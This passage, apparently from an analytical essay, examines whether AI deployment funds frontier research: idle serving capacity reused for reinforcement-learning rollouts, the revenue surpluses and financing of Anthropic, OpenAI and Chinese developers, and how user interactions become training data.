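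It is unclear how much of this progress is due to deployment. Customers gave companies a reason to speed up generation well before reinforcement learning took up so much of training. Today researchers would have a strong reason to do the same work even without customers.

### Why "inference" on a chip doesn't mean a customer

Much of the compute that a developer spends running models may go to research. Suppose a developer uses 60 percent of its compute for research and 40 percent to serve customers. If reinforcement learning takes 40 percent of the research compute, and generating rollouts takes 70 percent of that, then rollouts use about 17 percent of the developer's total. Classifying compute only by the type of calculation would count 57 percent as inference, although serving customers uses only 40 percent. Generating synthetic data and running internal agents would widen the gap.

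Describing a data centre or a new chip as "for inference" doesn't show that the money is being spent on deployment, since such a chip may also be well suited to generating rollouts for training. Similarly, most of Anthropic's chips could be running models at any given moment even if, as Downing reported, most of its compute went to research.

A single chip can switch from inference to training within minutes. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system in which GPUs that have finished their rollouts begin training on the completed rollouts while other GPUs are still generating. Labelling each machine as inference or training would not work in such a system, but a log of jobs could work if it recorded who each job was for.

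### How much serving capacity is idle

If researchers can run rollouts on chips that customers aren't using, deployment spending directly increases the compute available for research, with little disruption to customers. The size of the increase depends first on how many chips are idle.

Gao and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology examined a 24-hour record of requests to a Microsoft service. In the busiest minute, requests arrived at 1.7 times the average rate for the day. A company that sized its capacity for that minute would leave about 41 percent of that capacity unused on average. Traffic also jumps from second to second. In one five-minute window the peak was more than four times the average, so a company can't safely lend out all the capacity that looks idle.

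For Alder, the invented developer that spends $4 billion a year on serving compute, 41 percent would be worth about $1.6 billion. If Alder kept a fifth of its capacity free for sudden bursts, researchers could use about $0.8 billion worth of compute. That figure could be much lower if Alder already sold capacity during quiet hours to customers who don't need an immediate answer. *ModelLess* (2026) treats such batch work as another possible use of spare serving chips, alongside rollouts.

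In a separate test, Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter model. On average, this used 18.9 percent of the GPUs' computing units and 14.3 percent of their memory. Research could use less of the remaining capacity than these figures suggest, because generation leaves computing units waiting for memory even when a GPU is busy, and rollouts would have the same problem. The test was small, and there are no public figures for idle serving capacity at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

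### What it takes to borrow a serving chip

An operator can switch whole GPUs to rollouts when traffic is low and back when it rises, but reloading a model takes tens of seconds, long enough for customers to notice the delay. When Gao and colleagues tried this with the smaller of two models, one request in a hundred waited at least 1.17 seconds for its first token, against a target of 0.5 seconds.

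Their own system keeps the customer's model and the research model in memory together. It always gives customers' requests priority and moves a rollout elsewhere if it interferes with them. The system met its latency targets and raised training throughput by an average of 1.3 to 3.3 times, depending on the model and method. Much of that gain came from having more chips. The larger training run had 48 GPUs of its own and could borrow up to 64 more, yet with GRPO its throughput rose by only 46 percent on average.

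The two models had 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Sharing memory becomes harder as models grow, because a second large model takes up space that the first needs to keep track of long conversations. *ModelLess* avoids this by keeping one model at a time on each group of chips, but each handover takes seconds. Either approach might work for a frontier model, but no public test has shown either working at that scale.

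Interconnect, the network between chips, limits which research work can move to serving hardware. Updates need very fast links because the chips constantly exchange results. Rollouts, the outputs the model generates for training, are mostly independent of one another, so they can run on scattered machines. *RLBoost* (2025) keeps updates on reserved machines, whose GPUs are connected within each machine at 900 gigabytes per second. It sends rollouts to cheaper GPUs over a network link of 200 gigabits per second, about one thirty-sixth of that speed. The cheaper GPUs are "spot" capacity, which a cloud company rents out at a discount (71.5 percent, according to *Spotlight*, 2026) and can take back at short notice. The discount gives researchers a good reason to split the two jobs, but most serving capacity can take over only the rollouts unless its network is fast enough for updates.

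Distance matters because the rollout machines need new weights after each update. A model with 1 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending one copy would take at least 80 seconds on a 200-gigabit link and about 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit link. *SortedRL* reports that one rollout phase with a 32-billion-parameter model usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. Gao and colleagues sent only the changes to the weights, since more than 95 percent of the weights in their models stayed exactly the same from one step to the next. For their larger model on a 200-gigabit link, this cut the transfer from 96 seconds to 21. Serving chips in another city could therefore be useful for rollouts, provided that frontier models' weights change as little at each step.

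Contracts can also prevent a company that rents out its chips from taking them back overnight. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus data centres. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could recover the chips for a large training project but not for a single evening of low demand.

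Google may have less flexibility. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, by 许, reports a July 2026 discussion in which SemiAnalysis analysts argued that Google had leased out TPUs for long terms with no right to recall them, leaving it short of chips for training its own best models. This is the analysts' opinion, not a disclosure by Google. If they are right, Google can't use those chips for its own research until the leases end, even if they are well suited to the work.

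## Revenue that pays for later research

A developer has less need to borrow serving chips for research if its customers pay enough for it to rent more. The argument that customers fund research in this way has three premises:

1. Serving customers earns more than it costs, so the developer has a serving surplus.
2. The developer spends the surplus on research.
3. Nobody else would have paid for that research.

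Company accounts provide evidence on whether the surplus exists and where it goes.

### OpenAI's flywheel

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, attributes the company's growth to a "flywheel" of compute, research, products and revenue. Compute makes better research possible, research improves the models, better models attract customers, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls much the same cycle a "compute feedback loop".

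Friar's evidence is that OpenAI's revenue and compute grew together. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to over $20 billion. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in all three years.

Customers paying for the chips would produce this pattern, but it has other possible explanations. OpenAI may have had more demand than it could meet, in which case each new chip would bring in revenue no matter who had paid for it. Friar reads the figures this way, writing that the ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have meant faster growth. The figures therefore support the claim that compute increases revenue, but the argument about research funding depends on revenue paying for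 compute. Better models could also have attracted both customers and investors, making revenue and compute rise together without either causing the other.

Three yearly figures can't distinguish between these explanations, because any two quantities that triple every year will match closely. Figures in gigawatts also don't show how much compute went to research and how much to serving. Timing is another problem. Friar notes that securing compute takes "commitments made years in advance", so OpenAI must have ordered much of the capacity it used in 2025 based on expected revenue.

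Quarterly figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's amended prospectus, suggest that revenue and compute spending are only loosely linked over short periods. Revenue grew by 144 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while compute spending grew by about 64 percent. In the next quarter, revenue grew by 47 percent and compute spending by about 78 percent. Anthropic may have spent its spring revenue on summer compute, which would fit the flywheel, or contracts it had signed much earlier may have taken effect.

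Friar's later posts repeat the claim with some changes. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), from July, adds that product revenue, private capital and commercial partnerships "play different roles" in supporting growth, so customers are only one source of money. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), from September, again says that revenue "funds the next generation of research and infrastructure". None of the three posts gives a dollar figure for the OpenAI research that revenue funded.

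### Anthropic's surplus in 2025

By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion exceeded its spending on serving compute by $1.8 billion. That surplus equaled 44 percent of its spending on research compute. Anthropic's prospectus later put revenue slightly higher, at $4.585 billion, which would raise the share to 46 percent.

But Anthropic also had $2.9 billion of staff and other costs, which Epoch AI could not separate. If revenue went to those first, it ran out $1.1 billion before they were covered, and investors paid for all the research compute. The money all goes into one account, so no fact about the dollars themselves settles which bill the customers paid. There are two natural ways to do the sum:

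- generous measure = (revenue − serving compute) ÷ research compute
- strict measure = (revenue − all costs except research compute) ÷ research compute

For Anthropic in 2025, the generous measure is 44 percent and the strict one is below zero. The strict figure is too low because some of the $2.9 billion was pay for researchers, whom a company that only served customers would not have needed. But any company needs sales staff, engineers and offices to earn revenue, so the generous figure is too high.

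### Anthropic's surplus in 2026

Anthropic's position changed quickly. In the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports, it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute of every kind. The serving surplus therefore exceeded research compute by $7.341 billion. This difference doesn't depend on the disputed split between research and serving, because moving a dollar of compute from research to serving lowers both the surplus and research compute by a dollar. The generous measure, the surplus as a share of research compute, is at least 182 percent on any split. If a third of the compute served customers, the top of Downing's estimate, the surplus was about $13.3 billion and research compute about $6 billion.

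The strict measure also accounts for costs other than compute. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, so these costs came to about $8 billion. Revenue paid for all of them and for all but $693 million of the research compute. If research compute cost $6 billion, the strict measure is 88 percent.

In the third quarter, revenue exceeded total compute costs by $7.1 billion, and these other costs came to about $7.7 billion. Staff accounted for $1.711 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Another $2 billion or so was a charge for matching donations. The remaining $3.9 billion includes the share of sales that Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep when customers buy Anthropic's models through their cloud services. According to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*,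 Anthropic counts the customer's whole payment as revenue and then lists the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost. Its serving surplus therefore includes some money that it never gets to spend.

However, the donation charge and the $1.1 billion of staff costs that Anthropic paid in stock used no cash, so they did not reduce what it could spend on chips. Without them, the third-quarter operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $2.5 billion. Anthropic's operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier, they used $2 billion more than they brought in. Cash flow can make a growing company look financially stronger than it is, for instance when customers pay in advance. Still, customers' payments appear to have covered all of Anthropic's research compute in the first nine months of 2026.

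According to Sacra's breakdown, about $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. These give investors a claim on the company's shares. When Anthropic's value rises, so does the value of those claims, and accounting rules record the rise as an expense although no cash leaves the company. The breakdown contradicts *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), which attributes the loss largely to computing costs.

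### OpenAI and the smaller Chinese developers

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, made public through press reports, show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Subtracting the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent on serving compute from its revenue leaves about $5 billion, or roughly 60 percent of its spending on research compute. By the generous measure, OpenAI's customers covered a larger share of that spending than Anthropic's did that year, but by the strict measure they covered none of it, because the operating loss was more than twice the research compute bill. However, the compute figures and the accounts come from different reports, which may not categorize costs the same way.

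OpenAI's annualised revenue has since grown to over $40 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, or a little over $10 billion a quarter. But the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Even at August's rate, revenue would fall about $2.5 billion a quarter short of the compute bill, before OpenAI had paid any staff. If half the compute served customers, as in 2025, the revenue left after paying for that half would again cover about 60 percent of the cost of research compute.

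The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic. When customers buy through a cloud company, You and Bye point out, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment as revenue. Anthropic counts the full payment and subtracts the cloud company's share among its other costs, so the difference affects the generous measure but not the strict one.

MiniMax and Z.ai were much further from paying for their own research. The table gives both measures in dollars, using Epoch AI's figures for 2025 except for OpenAI's revenue and costs.

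| Developer and period | Revenue | Serving surplus | Research compute | Surplus as share of research compute | Revenue left after all costs except research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.1 billion | 44% | −$1.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | About $13.3 billion | About $6 billion | About 220% | About $5.3 billion |
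| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | About $5 billion | About $8 billion | About 60% | About −$13 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $15 million | $142 million | 11% | −$119 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $18 million | $183 million | 10% | −$102 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai are growing rapidly but still spend more than they earn. 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 MiniMax's revenue rose by 283 percent to $117 million and Z.ai's by 400 percent to 954 million yuan. Their adjusted losses also rose, to $293 million and 1.96 billion yuan. MiniMax spent 2.5 times its revenue on research and had a gross margin of 17.9 percent, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). Its gross profit would have covered about 7 percent of its research spending, which includes researchers' pay as well as compute.

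Revenue is heavily concentrated in two companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, by You and Bye's count. Six leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, together had about a tenth as much in September, according to Epoch AI research summarised in 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

### Does the surplus survive the cost of training?

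One objection is that the surplus exists only because the calculation leaves out training. A model earns money for perhaps a year before a better one replaces it, so training looks more like a running cost than a long-term investment. OpenAI, at least, has no surplus once that cost is included.

The objection is right about profit, but training costs shouldn't be subtracted when measuring the research budget that customers can support. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, which then earns $1.5 billion more than it costs to serve. The developer's profit is $0.5 billion, but it has $1.5 billion to spend on training the next model. Subtracting the first model's training cost from that budget would count research twice, once as a deduction and again as what the money is for. The objection does identify a limit on how much later research revenue can fund. If the next model costs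 $3 billion, customers can pay for only half of it, however profitable the last one was.

Uncertainty about what counts as serving is harder to dismiss. OpenAI spent $3.9 billion in 2025 on running models for people who don't pay, according to 张. If that money is part of the $8 billion of serving compute, counting it as a marketing expense would raise the surplus from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, or from 60 percent of research compute to about 110 percent. There is a case for counting it that way, since some free users later subscribe or see advertisements. For Anthropic in 2025, moving $0.5 billion from research compute to serving compute would lower the generous measure from 44 to 36 percent. The strict measure for OpenAI is the same under either treatment of free users, which is a good reason to look at both measures.

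### Price competition

Competition may also drive prices down until little surplus remains. Prices are falling. In July 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 Luna model 80 percent cheaper and took a fifth off the price of another, GPT-5.6 Terra.

The usual reply is that cheaper models attract more use. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that Anthropic can outrun falling prices if usage grows faster than the price per token declines. That is enough to keep revenue growing, but the surplus is a different matter because every extra token also costs something to serve:

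surplus = tokens sold × (price per token − serving cost per token)

OpenAI also reported that better software had reduced its serving costs by 20 percent. If a batch of tokens had sold for $100 and cost $10 to serve, an 80 percent price cut and a 20 percent cost reduction would bring those figures to $20 and $8. The surplus on each batch would fall from $90 to $12, and OpenAI would have to sell 7.5 times as many tokens to earn the same total surplus. If the batch had originally cost $30 to serve, it would now cost $24 and sell for $20, so extra usage would add to the loss. Serving costs for these models aren't public, so it's unclear which case is closer to the truth.

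Price cuts have so far had little effect on Anthropic's revenue. The company estimated that they lowered it by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. Over the same period, revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Adding back the $600 million would raise the third-quarter figure only to $1.78, so price cuts explain about a sixth of the fall. Anthropic attributes the fall mainly to $5 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones. It plans to replace that capacity with cheaper capacity as new data centres open.

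Developers that publish their weights are more exposed to competition, because anyone with enough chips can sell the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Twelve other companies were selling it there a day later, and 26 by the middle of September, eight of them for less than Z.ai charged. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days. Its sales of the model fell by 70 percent over that time, even though total use of the model grew by 17 percent.

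MiniMax's gross margin has also fallen sharply in at least one of its two businesses. In the first nine months of 2025, it was 69.4 percent on sales to developers and businesses and 4.7 percent on consumer apps. By the first half of 2026, developers and businesses supplied 63 percent of revenue. At the old margins, that mix would have produced an overall margin of about 46 percent, but the actual figure was 17.9 percent.

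DeepSeek, another Chinese developer that publishes its weights, is an exception. 张 reports an estimated gross margin of 70 to 80 percent on access to its V4 models, partly because DeepSeek serves them very efficiently. But only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek, so the high margin does not pay for much research.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, so a competitor has to build an equally good model before it can undercut them. But customers move between the two companies when one releases a better model, according to Sacra. The surplus therefore depends on staying near the frontier, which gives both companies a strong commercial reason to spend it on research.

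Lower demand would be a more serious threat than lower prices. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its cloud commitments would remain. The company owes $69.8 billion under these commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, and customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. If many customers left, researchers could use the idle chips for a while, but Anthropic would have less and less money to pay for them.

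### Where the surplus goes

Even a large surplus advances the frontier only if managers spend it on research. They could instead hire sales staff, run advertisements, build products or save the money.

According to its accounts, Anthropic's revenue rose by $30.7 billion between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, and its compute spending rose by $14.4 billion. So at most 47 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went to research compute, and the real figure must be lower because some of the new compute served customers. About 28 cents improved the company's cash flow. Much of the rest presumably went to staff, cloud companies' shares of sales and other costs, some of which also supported research.

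Even if only half of the extra compute went to research, Anthropic's researchers still had about $7 billion more compute than a year earlier. Anthropic also has a motive to keep spending this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the company to be saying in its prospectus that its core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

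OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its revenue grew rapidly in 2025, but most of its additional compute went to serving customers. It has also developed its own chip, Jalapeño, for running models. Friar reports that in tests on three public models, the chip generated 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as commercial systems. The chip looks like spending on products, though researchers could also use it to generate rollouts.

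Anthropic's savings make it hard to tell how an additional dollar of revenue affects its research. Mowshowitz calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. With that much in the bank, it can pay for its research through a bad quarter, and an unexpectedly good quarter may only add to the balance. So even if, in accounting terms, customers paid for all of Anthropic's research compute in 2026, somewhat lower revenue might not have changed that year's research.

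## Expected revenue and the capital it attracts

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic roughly double its revenue in the first six months of 2025, Zinner reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Investors made up the difference, presumably because they expected that customers' payments would soon cover these costs. A year later, revenue had grown so much that compute and infrastructure took only 55 percent of it.

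Deployment may matter more as evidence to investors than as a source of cash. A dollar of surplus from serving models pays for at most a dollar of research. But if the customer who provided it will probably spend more next year, that dollar may also lead investors to put in several more. The surplus alone would then understate what deployment contributes.

### How customers help a developer raise money

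A shareholder buys a claim on future profits, so signs of larger profits make a share worth more today. A lender doesn't gain from unusually high profits and mainly cares whether the borrower can keep up fixed payments for years. Signed customers and fast growth help persuade both to provide capital.

Some of Anthropic's contracts link funding directly to sales. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts attached to the company's prospectus, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The public copies black out the targets, so outsiders can't tell how much funding an extra dollar of sales would release.

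### The $50 billion buildout

In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, of which $34.5 billion was for chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres.

The chip financing works like this:

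1. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows from investors and buys the machines. Funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, lead the lenders.
3. Anthropic pays rent, which AI XPV Platform uses to repay the debt with interest.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. Broadcom then covers what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

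Senior lenders get their money back before junior lenders do. The table shows how the terms differ.

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Supplier's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, senior (A1) | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Broadcom |
| Chips, senior (A2) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| Chips, junior (B) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | None |
| Five data centres | $15.2 billion | 7.75% at Lake Mariner | Google, in part |

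If Anthropic defaulted while it still owed rent on the full $34.5 billion, and the machines sold for $20 billion, the senior lenders would receive that $20 billion plus $10 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would lose everything. If the machines were worthless, the senior lenders would be $1 billion short because Broadcom's payment is capped. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as machines arrive, and Anthropic's rent reduces the debt along the way.

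The data centre loans also depend on an intermediary, Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. At each of the five sites, a project company borrows to construct the building and leases it to Fluidstack. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the loss. At Lake Mariner, for instance, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the site's developer. Lenders there still required 7.75 percent interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to possible construction delays and to limits on Google's support.

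### Anthropic's credit and its suppliers' credit

The junior chip debt is the clearest evidence that expected revenue can attract loans. Investors lent $4.5 billion with no protection except Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the machines. But that is only 13 percent of the chip debt and 9 percent of all the debt in the case. For the rest, lenders could also rely on Broadcom or Google, which have longer records and more varied income.

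The difference in interest rates gives a rough value for that support. The gap between 5.75 and 8.5 percent is 2.75 points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to these lenders, since they are also repaid first. The gap doesn't measure how much they would have lent without Broadcom. Investors who would risk $4.5 billion on Anthropic at 8.5 percent might not have risked $34.5 billion at any rate Anthropic could afford.

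The suppliers' support is also partly evidence about revenue. Broadcom would lose billions if Anthropic failed and the machines sold cheaply, so it must think Anthropic will probably pay. But it also profits from selling more chips, so it could accept a risk that an ordinary lender would refuse. Google has a similar motive. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had promised to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. It describes these guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs in competition with Nvidia's chips.

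Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. Under a March 2026 agreement, it will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt each quarter, according to Rijo. A $1 billion rent payment deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Deferring rent on those terms makes sense only if Anthropic expects much more revenue later. The rate is close to the 8.5 percent on the junior debt, so lenders may want roughly 9 percent when they rely mainly on Anthropic's promise to repay.

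Epoch AI regards the buildout as a good test of expected revenue because investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue soared. But some lenders may have committed after seeing much of that growth, since an earlier Epoch AI article reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for deals of this size, but suppliers' credit could run short as the deals grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. At the price of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion, and Broadcom would have to back about $600 billion of that to cover the same share as before.

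Only some of this money supports research, because Anthropic also needs chips to earn the revenue that pays its rent. If research keeps its 2025 share of 60 percent, about $21 billion of the $34.5 billion would go to research chips.

### The November 2026 share sale

Anthropic's stock-market listing is better evidence of confidence in the company than the debt deals are, because no supplier guarantees the price of a share. The public offering raised $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same $83 price. The combined $117.6 billion was about three and a half times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Suppliers contributed 22 percent of that total, and they may have had the same mixed motives as in the debt deals.

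Anthropic's IPO price was above the initial range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate, so the valuation was about 22 times annualised revenue. In May, when annualised revenue was about $47 billion, investors had valued the company at $965 billion, or about 21 times. The similar multiples fit the idea that investors value Anthropic largely by its revenue, though two valuations are too few to prove it.

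If that ratio held for each extra dollar, another $1 of annualised revenue would have added about $22 to Anthropic's value and $1.75 to the proceeds of the November sale. That $1.75 would be several times the extra research compute that accompanied each extra dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which was at most 47 cents. But the sale happens once, while customers may pay every year, and investors may be responding to the quality of the models, which also attracts customers.

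Investors seem to react to revenue itself. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by around 4 percent after reports that its quarterly growth had slowed to about 45 percent. He thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known the company was having a difficult quarter.

A lab does not necessarily spend the money it raises on research. Anthropic had spent little of what it raised before the listing, and the November sale nearly doubled its cash. Unspent money can still help secure future compute by making long contracts more credible. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Suppliers would be less willing to reserve that much capacity for a company with little cash and no record of growth.

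Such contracts also make a slowdown in demand more dangerous for the research budget. Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

OpenAI has depended more heavily on outside capital. Its 2025 revenue covered only 38 percent of its costs. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors. Microsoft is also a major shareholder, so some of the capital it invested in OpenAI may have returned to it as payment for computing.

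### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, its free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. According to Epoch AI, the rapid growth in users and revenue that followed set off the boom in AI computing. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew by about 70 percent a year.

Investors acted before ChatGPT had earned much. Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, on 23 January 2023, nine days before OpenAI introduced a paid version of ChatGPT. Payments from ChatGPT's users therefore can't explain the investment. Evidence of demand might explain some of it, but only part, since the press had reported talks between the two companies in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

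The jump in Nvidia's sales reflects much more than the growth of frontier research. Cloud companies and many other businesses also bought chips, so frontier developers got only part of the new supply. But OpenAI clearly benefited, as its computing power rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later.

A similar boom might have started without ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic both had unreleased chatbots in 2022, and releasing either could have shown investors that the public wanted one. In that case ChatGPT only brought the investment forward, perhaps by a year or so. OpenAI's product would then deserve less credit for the boom, but deployment in general would not, because another company's deployment would have started it.

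### Frontier research without customers

The argument that customers fund research also holds only if nobody else would have paid for it. Several developers have done advanced research with little or no revenue from AI products, and their records show how much research other funding can support.

OpenAI reached the frontier on outside funding. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and raised more than $130 million in donations, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. A year later it had GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, and it began selling access to its models only in mid-2020. GPT-4, the leading model for much of 2023, finished its main training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. So neither ChatGPT's revenue nor the investment boom that followed paid for that training.

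This is strong evidence that frontier research could start without customers, but such research was far cheaper then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 cost over $100 million. At OpenAI's 2025 rate of spending on research compute, Microsoft's entire 2019 investment would have lasted about six weeks. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and planned to sell the technology, so expected revenue played a part even in that early funding.

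DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early research. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek got close to the frontier, but it could learn from what the leaders had already shown to work.

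A hedge fund would struggle to pay for frontier research at 2026 levels. High-Flyer reportedly managed about $8 billion in early 2025. If it charged a 2 percent fee and kept a fifth of a 25 percent gain, it would collect $560 million in a year. Anthropic's research compute cost an estimated $6 billion or so in the first half of 2026, so $560 million would have covered less than three weeks of it. Cheaper computing and more efficient methods would make the money last longer, but probably not ten times longer.

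Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, shows that investors will fund a developer with no product. By the spring of 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. In November 2025, Sutskever argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the company was closer to its rivals than its budget suggested, because they used much of their compute to serve customers. Only about half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025, which supports his argument, but that half cost about $8 billion, more than twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Outsiders couldn't tell how close the company had come to the frontier, because it had no public model to test.

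Its funding also depended partly on deployment. Investors offered those billions after ChatGPT had shown how large the market for AI could be, and they presumably hoped to profit from a later product. Without any successful AI products, Sutskever's reputation might still have attracted money, but probably much less.

Google and Meta are the strongest counterexamples because advertising gives them far more money than a hedge fund or a new company has. Google DeepMind's research probably used slightly more computing power than OpenAI's in 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged Google DeepMind to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents but still a serious competitor. Google also sells AI services through its cloud business, but it could have paid for DeepMind's research without that revenue.

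Meta's record suggests that money is not the only obstacle to frontier capability. At the end of 2025 it owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, although some were not yet running and many served its recommender systems. Meta had promised its new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", yet in spring 2026 Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up.

Google could probably pay for research at 2026 levels from advertising alone. Its spending on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, was running at about $22 billion a year in early 2026, and its parent company made more than $100 billion of operating profit in 2025. That spending is close to the $25 billion or so of compute that OpenAI's researchers would get in 2026 from an even split, and Google pays less for the same amount of computing. Doubling research spending every year would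 be harder to sustain, because Google's would reach about $170 billion in 2029. The large cloud companies already put most of their operating profits into chips, data centres and other capital spending, so they too may need AI revenue to keep expanding at that pace.

Google had the money to invest heavily in AI before it chose to do so. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017, but Alphabet's capital spending was about $32 billion in both 2022 and 2023, and rose to about $91 billion only in 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that customers would pay for advanced models. Competition from those companies and demand for Google's own cloud services probably explain part of the increase. Without AI products on the market, Google could have replaced much of the research money that OpenAI and Anthropic raised, but it would have had less reason to do so.

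## How user interactions are turned into training data

Customers give a developer usage data as well as money. A conversation with a chatbot shows what someone wanted and sometimes whether the answer helped, and a developer can train the next version of its model on millions of these conversations. Several companies have published results from doing this. Their products usually improved by the measures the companies chose, but there is much less evidence that the models became more capable at anything else.

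### What users reveal

A signal is explicit when a user deliberately judges an answer, for instance by clicking a thumbs-up or choosing between two answers. It is implicit when the developer infers the judgement from something the user did for another reason, such as accepting a line of code. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws the line differently and calls even a heart emoji an implicit signal.

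| Signal | Kind | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
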